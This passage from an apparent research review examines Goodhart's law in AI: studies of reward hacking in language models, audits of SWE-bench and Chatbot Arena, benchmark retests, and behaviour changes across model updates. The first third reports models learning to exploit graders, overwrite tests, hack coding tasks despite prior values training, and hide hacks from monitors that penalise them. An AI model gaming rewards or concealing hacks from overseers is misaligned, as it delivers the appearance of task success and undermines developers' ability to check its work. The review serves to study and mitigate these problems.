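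Training explains less of these results than it appears to. The same number of plans taken from the untrained model, with no feedback, covered 53.75% of the corrections, so training added 7.5 percentage points. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, at 60.6% against 52.1%. Training did improve precision in the historical systems, from 84% to 91%, and the loopholes found through training lasted longer against new rules than those found by a search that did not change the model.

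The judge that matches strategies to corrections, another language model, may also give broad plans too much credit, as Liu and colleagues admit. In one system, a traveller earns points for every dollar saved on a flight. The trained model proposed a plan that combined hidden-city ticketing (buying a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the real destination and getting off at the stopover) with several other tricks, and the judge matched this one plan to nine of the ten corrections. The judge did agree with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs of strategy and correction.

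In this example, the reward works for the traveller, who gets a cheap flight, but the result undermines the airline's goal, for which the contract was only a proxy. This is Goodhart's adversarial mechanism, with a trained model helping one side. The study provides evidence that models can find such loopholes, but because everything was simulated, it doesn't show how much damage they would do.

### Models that were slow to hack

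EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wanted to study reward hacking but had trouble producing any. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits are as simple as inserting a certain comment, while others are difficult even for good open models. Each problem contains hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

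EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many variations. Unless told to look for hacks, the models learned hacking very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of the growth in measured hacking was spurious, because some buggy programs that weren't hacks also passed the weaker tests.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS used them about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack, so the difference was in how readily they did it.

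Model family therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers easily got Qwen 3 models to hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B learns to overwrite the tests. Deng and colleagues got the same model and an even smaller one to hack.

The exploits themselves may explain more. Training can only reinforce a hack that the model has tried. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding the hack, 16 attempts at a problem give a 1.6% chance of finding it at least once, and 64 attempts give a 6.2% chance. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier with more attempts per problem. Their study had only two loopholes, so each successful hack made the next more likely. EleutherAI spread its problems over 26 kinds of exploit. Success with one kind helps with the others only if the model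 generalises, and EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 does not do this well.

How often a model cheats can also depend on the difficulty of the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games with built-in opportunities to cheat. For most of the models and games, cheating became more common as the game got harder. This makes sense, because a model that can easily win honestly gains little by cheating.

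Some of the negative results could be due to short training runs. Deng and colleagues ran 325 training runs and recorded when hacks first made up half of all attempts. The timing varied a lot between training set-ups and even between repeated runs of the same set-up. Models that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner. A short run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a longer one would be safe. In EleutherAI's models, hacking was still slowly increasing when training ended, so a longer run might have had a different result.

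The last possible explanation is that the reward measures the goal itself. Çağatan and Zhao included two puzzles with such a reward. In one, Distributional Shift, which tests whether a model can handle a changed layout, training raised the score on both familiar and new layouts at every model size. The same method had failed with the same models in Boat Race, so this is the cleanest comparison for any of these explanations.

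But a correct reward does not guarantee success. In Island Navigation, most of the models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they failed to distinguish it from the destination. Drowning ended the game quickly, which lost them fewer points than wandering about. The reward matched the goal and the models scored badly on both, so this was not a Goodhart effect.

In these experiments, harmful effects occur only when a model can also get reward for something other than the goal and learns to do so during training. The model family and training set-up then influence how soon reward hacking becomes dominant.

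### What the remedies achieve

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, didn't change the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues tried a similar penalty in three of their historical rule systems, and it hardly changed how many loopholes the model found. Their most effective defence was to make the model's plans less varied, which reduced the share of corrections it rediscovered from 70% to 57%. Much larger fines for breaking the rules delayed the first loophole but barely changed the total number found.

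Developers can also collect fresh human judgements during training and build a new reward model from them. In Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same distance *d* into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and four rounds, the earlier peak of 1.36 would rise to about 3.2. They calculated this gain but did not test it. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round can be added together, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

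In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, forbidding hacks delayed and reduced hacking during training but did not prevent it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found the same for instructions to obey the rules of a game. Training a model to have good values beforehand did not prevent hacking either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), GPT-OSS 20B received such training before reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks. It still learned to hack, including on new tasks that nobody could pass honestly because their tests contradicted the instructions.

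In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model to hack its reward during training, so that it learns to hack when asked instead of as a general habit. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites work by Azarbal and colleagues in which this method reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The blog also reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that it may be hard to choose a good instruction in advance.

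Another approach tries to confine what a model learns about hacking to a part that can be removed. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, an informal blog post, describes an experiment with adapters (small sets of extra weights), one of which was used for this. The method suppressed about 63% of the hacking. Earlier methods that used labelled examples of hacks suppressed close to 100%, but developers won't have labelled examples of a hack they don't yet know about.

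Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking can teach it to hide the hacks, which makes the monitor less useful.

Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the training set-up in advance. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in a larger one. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They then used the simulator to find a better order for the same training problems, which let the model train for 96.6% longer before hacking took over. Going from easy problems to hard ones, a natural way to teach, made hacking worse. Reordering has a large benefit for a change that adds no new data, but it only delays hacking. The method also requires a detector for the specific hacks, and Deng and colleagues tested it on just two loopholes.

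The most direct remedy is to repair the grader by making the tests read-only, adding hidden tests and closing each loophole as it appears. Deng and colleagues expect this to get harder as training moves from short coding problems to realistic environments, which have far more parts that a model could tamper with. Rules added in response to exploits can also miss the underlying loophole. Liu and colleagues added rules after each exploit, but many of them banned only the wording of a plan, so over 100 rounds of training the model kept finding plans that complied with the new rule and worked the same way.

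## Do benchmark scores lose their meaning once developers aim at them?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish results on well-known benchmarks with each new model, and customers, investors and journalists compare the numbers. This gives developers good reason to aim for high scores, even if they never train a model on the tasks. A benchmark can stop being useful in at least four ways, and only one of them requires anyone to aim at the score, though people tend to blame Goodhart's law for the failure.

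Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it no longer separates them. If two models score 98% and 99% on a 500-problem test, they differ by only five problems. Saturation can be a sign of success, as when every student in a class honestly earns a 2.1.

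Some test items are defective from the day the benchmark appears, because the grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones.

The last problem is that developers may tune a model until it does well on a particular kind of test, or try many versions and publish only the best result.

| Problem | Does anybody have to aim at the score? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | No, though a developer could do it on purpose | Write new questions of equal difficulty, or get the model to recite the old ones |
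| Saturation | No | Look for scores close to the maximum |
| Defective items | No | Have experts check the tasks and the grader |
| Tuning or selection | Yes | Measure the chosen model again, or use a different test of the same ability |

The problems can also make each other worse, as happened with the best-known test of AI programming.

### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, takes each problem from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it was before the change, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 judged good, which became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5% to 10%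 of those were flawed.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by just six percentage points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of whether the models or the test were to blame. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the model had no way of knowing. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

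These 138 problems were the hardest in the set, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, already 16.4% of the whole benchmark and well above Epoch's estimate. Epoch AI's page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed" but still mentions the old figure of 5% to 10%.

OpenAI also found contamination, first in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them requires an `edit_only` parameter, which the problem description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was probably added around version 4.1 of the software. Even a skilled programmer who had never seen the real fix would almost certainly have failed this defective test, so passing it was evidence of memory rather than skill.

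Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, so a lead of a few points was poor evidence of better programming. This doesn't prove that memorization caused the rise, since older models may have solved some of the same problems and a model can sometimes guess a name.

To check other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per problem trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some problems or fixes, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI published examples instead of rates, so the results show that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but not which of them benefited most.

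Almost all of this could have happened without optimisation pressure. The defects existed in 2024, and programmers had published the code for other programmers. OpenAI presents no evidence that any developer deliberately trained on the answers.

Tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI models' fixes for 95 of the 500 problems and would have rejected many that passed the tests. Passing was always a proxy for a usable fix, so this gap alone is not a Goodhart effect. It would become one if maintainers rejected a growing share of passing fixes as developers aimed harder at the test.

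In February, OpenAI recommended that everyone switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher then classed 200 (27.4% of all 731) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

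The other 445 tasks did not get this closer review, so the true share may be higher. Models can still pass some broken tasks. If they couldn't, the highest possible score would be about 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers' count, but the best model reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that they accept an incomplete fix, a defect the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Because some defects lower scores and others raise them, nobody can correct a score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

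An audit like this also can't show how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% was real progress. Measuring that would take new tasks of the same difficulty.

OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, and OpenAI decided what to audit and which rivals to probe. A company may benefit when the industry drops a test on which it is not ahead. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, it began with contamination in its own model, and five months later it had to retract its advice. These facts make a self-serving verdict less likely. It would still be better for someone without a competing model to repeat the audits, which is possible because the tasks are public.

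### The best of 27 versions

Selection is easier to study on Chatbot Arena, a website that has ranked chatbots since 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and sets the probability that it beats chatbot *j* at π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). The published scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

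In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on LMArena's site and published only their preferred version's score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories, and took this as a sign that only some developers knew private testing was possible. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the system could handle.

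Choosing the highest of several noisy scores is an example of the regressional mechanism, like picking the child with the top mark, whoever is right about access. The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues simulated it but gave two inconsistent descriptions of the result, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and a gain of about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that both figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes between versions. Its own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

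Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. As LMArena pointed out, the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who submits many versions exploits that noise. The margins were about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 11. The highest of 27 equally good versions would on average score about two standard deviations, or 21 points, above its true score. LMArena's figure is lower because the noise shrinks with more votes per version.

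So luck alone probably adds 10 to 20 points, not 100. A model with a 20-point lead wins 53% of the time. Hardly any user would notice that difference, but it can move a model several places up the leaderboard.

The rest of the simulated gain comes from real differences between versions. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this part is harmless because benchmarks are meant to help developers find their best model. That is right only if the best model for Arena voters is also the best one for everybody else. The luck does disappear as new votes come in, as the note also argues, but slowly if the old votes still count. A model with 3,000 lucky votes and 3,000 new ones keeps half of the lead it gained by luck.

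Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer could tune a model for the site. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, but with different shares of Arena conversations. Another AI model judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

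"The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that the ArenaHard gain from training on Arena data was specific to Arena. LMArena replies that no human voted in the experiment, so it does not show what would happen on the real site. The conclusion is also doubtful because ArenaHard's questions came from real people, and a chatbot can get much better at answering such questions without getting better at multiple-choice exams like MMLU. The experiment does show that Arena data is valuable, and some companies have much more of it than others (Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total). But the experiment shows at most a weak Goodhart effect, because MMLU scores barely fell.

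Some of the site's problems arise even when developers don't aim at its scores. Its scores rely on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But visitors' questions change over time, and by early 2025 the site had stopped showing most older models to voters. A model removed when most questions were in English keeps a score based on those questions, and Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that this can change the ranking of the remaining models.

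Both sides have interests at stake. Several members of the research team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena depends on the companies it ranks. In response to the criticism, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. LMArena is now called Arena. Its April 2026 policy requires a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version.

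### New questions for old tests

The most direct way to check whether a benchmark score is still meaningful is to create a new test of the same kind and compare the results. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years and had often adjusted their models based on test scores, so Goodhart's law should apply to these benchmarks if it applies anywhere in AI.

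They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same sources of pictures and the same labelling instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance can explain only about one point of the drop on a set of 10,000 pictures, so either researchers had fitted their models to the old test or the new pictures were harder.

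The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test, although fitting to the old one should have hurt the newest models most, because they came after the most rounds of adjustment. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% on the original ImageNet test to 44.0% on the new one, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the gap between them grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old one, minus 20.2 points. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new pictures. They therefore attribute the drop to harder pictures and consider fitting to the test unlikely.

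Whether newer models coped better with the change depends on whether one counts the points of accuracy lost or the relative rise in error rate. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost the fewest points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of a much weaker model less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The models' stable order is stronger evidence, because it is the same by either measure.

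A cleaner experiment would split one collection at random and hide half of it for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such split for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, does something similar. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and the winners are chosen by their scores on a hidden part. In another 2019 study, Roelofs and co-authors compared the two scores across many contests and found little overfitting, even though contestants were openly competing for the visible score.

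Language models are a harder case because they can memorise text. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) retested them on school mathematics. The old test, GSM8k, had been public since 2021. The team, from the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from AI and kept them secret. To check that the two sets matched, they showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit also solved about as many new problems as old ones.

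The largest drops on the new problems were about eight percentage points, and almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and France's Mistral models did worse. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard dropped a lot, which Zhang and colleagues call evidence of Goodhart's law. Phi-2's score was inflated by six points, but the model could still do the mathematics, solving more than half of the new problems.

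Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops in score (a rank correlation of about 0.6). Memorization therefore explains some of the inflation but probably not all of it.

The leading models' scores didn't drop, perhaps because their developers were more careful to avoid contamination, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems without it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model.

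If they are right, a model gains nothing from having seen a question it could have solved anyway. This would also explain why contamination seems to matter more on SWE-bench Verified, where some problems depend on a function name that isn't stated. Even the best model can't deduce that name, so it gains from having memorized it.

The reassuring evidence is old. The ImageNet study predates chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues ran their last tests in July 2024. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8k by then, so repeating the study with the leading models of 2026 would mostly measure saturation. An equivalent test today would need a fresh set of programming problems as difficult as those in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro doesn't qualify, because its designers meant it to be harder. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix, but this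 shows only that one of the four problems was smaller.

### Why the order can survive

Suppose a leaked answer key adds five points to every model's score. Each score is now wrong, but the models' order and the gaps between them are unchanged. The order and gaps also stay the same if a new test is harder for every model by the same amount. Two models change order only when the inflation in their scores differs by more than the real gap between them.

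For example, if the inflation varies between models with a standard deviation of two points, a model that is really 20 points worse than another will almost never score higher. A model that is five points worse will score higher about 4% of the time, and a model that is one point worse will score higher about 36% of the time.

This makes the ImageNet result less surprising. The models' scores there ranged from 21% to 83%, so a few points of uneven fitting could not have changed their order much. When the best models are within a point or two of each other, the same unevenness makes their order close to arbitrary. Developers also compete hardest, and buyers most want to know which model is better, when scores are this close.

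Whether a benchmark's decay matters depends on its use. A benchmark can decay a lot and still show whether models have improved since 2023, but a buyer choosing between this month's two leading models needs one that has decayed much less. A safety team needs to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous task at all, which even a correct ranking doesn't show. OpenAI also uses coding benchmarks for this purpose, as part of its framework for judging whether its models are safe to release.

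### Specialising without cheating

Testing a model on new questions of the same kind can reveal contamination but not specialisation. If a developer trains a model heavily on school mathematics because the benchmark tests it, the model will do just as well on new school mathematics questions, so its score is accurate. But the model will be weaker in abilities that the developer neglected because nobody tested them. The ImageNet and GSM8k retests could not have detected this weakness.

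*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) analyses the problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each task *f* in a large set has a weight μ(*f*) for how much it matters to society. The evaluator wants the model θ with the highest weighted average score, Σ μ(*f*) *f*(θ), but knows only some of the tasks. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds the model it expects to score best.

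They prove that if the evaluator always uses a fixed, published set that leaves something out, the developer will build the wrong model in some situations. The proof adds one untested task that matters enormously and that only a different model does well, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues about hackable proxies is similar and has the same limitation.

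Their remedy is for the evaluator to pick tasks at random and keep them secret until the model is finished. Suppose a model has two skills, mathematics and law, which matter equally. The developer has limited resources, so the squares of the two skill levels can add up to at most 1. If the developer knows the benchmark contains only mathematics, it puts everything into mathematics. The levels are then 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5. If the developer thinks mathematics and law are equally likely to come up, its best choice is about 0.71 for each, which raises the average to 0.71.

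A developer that believes a test might cover law would train its model in law, even if the evaluator has no law questions. An evaluator that says less about its test can therefore get developers to improve abilities it cannot measure.

The plan depends on the developer's beliefs being accurate. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most 4*B* times the total variation distance between those beliefs and the true weights. *B* is the most by which one model can beat another on any single task, and the distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This guarantee is weak because no model can be more than *B* worse than the best one anyway, so the limit is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. The limit can also be far higher than the actual loss. If the developer in the example expects mathematics 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1 and the theorem allows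 a loss of up to 0.4, but the actual loss is 0.014.

Keeping tasks secret also becomes less effective over time, because each round of testing reveals some of them and the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Testing on fewer tasks per round slows this down but makes the scores noisier. The evaluator can also keep adding tasks to cover what it has missed, using evidence such as users' complaints. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, *k* = σ*a*/(√*a* − σ), where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, and *a* is the total number of tasks multiplied by the rate at which the evaluator corrects its gaps.

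With 400 right-or-wrong questions, a correction rate of 10% and σ = 0.5, the formula gives an optimum of about three questions per round. A score based on three questions has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, which would make a leaderboard useless. The formula weights noise and misdirected training equally, but an evaluator ranking close rivals would care far more about noise, so the formula is best read as an illustration of the trade-off.

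They also simulated the game with results from 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and let the evaluator know about only four. Random selection worked well when the developer knew about most of the skills and had enough sample tasks to train with. With a published test, the developer specialised in the four known skills, however many questions the test contained. The secret test slowly lost its advantage over 200 rounds without correction, but with correction the harm peaked and then shrank.

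The paper used real questions but simulated the developer, so its results depend on assumptions about how developers behave, especially the assumption that every improvement in one skill takes resources from another. Real developers can also improve many skills at once by using more computing power or better methods, in which case other skills would suffer less when developers aim at a test. The paper gives a good reason to expect specialisation, but measuring it would require comparing models from developers who knew the test with models from developers who did not, on tasks that neither group expected.

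Private tests also have a drawback, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods is risky. Secrecy would prevent audits like the two of SWE-bench. OpenAI could examine the defective tasks because they were public, and anyone who doubts its verdict can read them. With a secret benchmark, outsiders would see only the scores, so they couldn't check the tasks even if 30% were broken.

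Zhang and colleagues kept their mathematics problems secret but promised to publish them by June 2025, or sooner if open models scored about 95%. Secrecy protects the test while people are using it, and publication lets outsiders check it later, though by then anyone who relied on a faulty score will already have made their decision.

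## Does Hyrum's law hold for language models?

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, but a company that has built a product on a language model cares whether its own requests will still work after the provider replaces the model. Suppose a shop's software sends each customer email to a model with a prompt (the instructions a model receives) asking for one word, "refund", "delivery" or "other", and uses the answer to forward the email to the right desk. If a new version of the model replies "Refund." with a capital letter and a full stop, software that looks for the exact word "refund" will stop forwarding those emails, even though the model has sorted them correctly.

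### An interface with almost no contract

The courier whose API listed delivery prices at least promised the prices, though not their order. The provider of a language model promises access to the model and specifies the message format, but promises hardly anything about what the replies will contain. tianpan.co (2026), a programmer's blog, observes that providers' policies cover how long a version will stay available but include almost nothing about whether the next one will behave the same way. In ordinary software, a change in version number from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4 is usually a promise that nothing will break, but a model's version number carries no such promise.

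Almost everything a prompt relies on is part of an implicit interface. Developers use trial and error to find wording that works, and *Portability of LLM Prompts*, a short blog post, says that anyone who changes models has to retest and readjust every prompt. Other software may also rely on the prompt. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* points out that prompts enforce the output format that later programs need.

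Taken literally, though, Hyrum's law is less plausible for a language model than for a hash table. A model accepts any text, so it has far more possible behaviours than users, and nobody can depend on its reply to a prompt that nobody has sent. A more useful question is how often an update changes the behaviours that people rely on.

### Two versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave an early answer by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One experiment gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for "the code only". The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, which made the full reply invalid as a program. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed. The newer model was better at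 these problems, but it would have broken any product that ran its replies directly.

In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. Updates could also improve a product. A program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions got 1.2% right with the March version and 37.8% with the June version, apparently in part because the March version often didn't use the format the program required.

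The result that made headlines came from the first version of the paper, in which the researchers asked GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell sharply between March and June, and some reporters concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

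Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that people had confused what a model can do (capability) with what it does in response to a particular prompt (behaviour). They noticed that every number in the test was prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On their account, neither version could tell whether a number was prime, so GPT-4 had not lost that ability.

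Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their own test, and the March version still did much better, with 84% accuracy against 51% for the June version. The two teams' results probably differed because they chose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, so most could be recognised from a small factor such as 2 or 5.

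The revised figures still support the distinction between capability and behaviour. The March version scored 84.0% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and 59.6% when it did not. The June version mostly gave a bare yes or no even when asked to reason, and scored 51% either way. So most of the gap between the versions arose because the instruction to reason step by step no longer had its old effect. Neither team showed whether other wording would have worked on the June version.

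Whether the capability survived hardly matters for Hyrum's law. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that it is "little comfort to a frustrated ChatGPT user" to hear that the capability still exists but needs a new prompt.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Developers often don't know everything their product relies on. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to requirements that a prompt leaves out. For each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 requirements that a developer might have, such as reminding travellers about visas. Some requirements came from published prompts and the rest from a language model, and human annotators helped select the final list.

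Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. Yang and colleagues rotated the selection to produce 20 prompts per task, so that every requirement appeared in half of them. They ran each prompt on 100 test inputs and checked every reply against all 20 requirements, using either a short program or another language model. The model that checked replies agreed with a human reviewer in 95.6% of sampled cases.

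In the first experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini often met requirements that the prompt did not mention. In 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. A developer who tested such a prompt would see the right behaviour and have no reason to ask for it, which is how an implicit interface forms.

To study updates, Yang and colleagues compared three 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and separately compared Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3. They measured how often replies met each requirement under each prompt. After an update, most of these rates stayed within one percentage point or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Rates fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim. In two further tasks, health advice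 and lesson planning, the loss rates were 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones.

Some of the 22.9% is probably noise. With 100 inputs and a model that answers partly at random, a second run of the same version could easily score a point or two lower. But chance alone would produce a fall of more than 20 points in at most about one in 400 comparisons, so the large losses are mostly real. The requirements were plausible, but they were chosen for research and no actual customers relied on them. The study is good evidence that updates change unpromised behaviour, but it does not show how many users such changes hurt.

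### Right answers that an update loses

An update loss, also called a regression or a negative flip, is a case that an older version of a model handled correctly and a newer version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted update losses in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows five of their results. MATH is a set of mathematics problems harder than those in GSM8K, and HumanEval tests programming.

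| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old version's right answers that the new one got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | GSM8K | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | HumanEval | +1.2 | 12.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 missed 274 of the 999 questions that Qwen2 had answered correctly, but it correctly answered about 520 that Qwen2 had missed. Many of Qwen2's correct answers to those 274 questions were probably lucky guesses, since the test is multiple-choice and the misses were concentrated among the questions on which Qwen2 had been least confident. A new model would not reliably repeat those guesses. Lucky guesses are much rarer on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number, and Qwen2.5 missed only 4.2% of the questions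 that Qwen2 had answered correctly there.

Sheng and Lu tested whether a developer could predict which cases an update would break, using signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to the same text. No signal was best for every task. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while comparisons between versions helped most often with harder mathematics and code.

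Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, confidence ranked a random lost answer as riskier than a random preserved one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a developer usually doesn't know which questions the old model answered correctly. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

Newer versions of commercial models also get some answers wrong that older versions got right. Search engineers now use language models to grade how relevant a passage is to a query, which people used to do. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama against human grades, keeping two grading prompts fixed and changing only the model version.

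The effect of an update depends on both the model and the prompt. Llama and Gemini Flash Lite generally improved from one version to the next. But when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under the simpler prompt, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other. The same update slightly improved agreement under the second prompt, which grades a passage against a list of questions.

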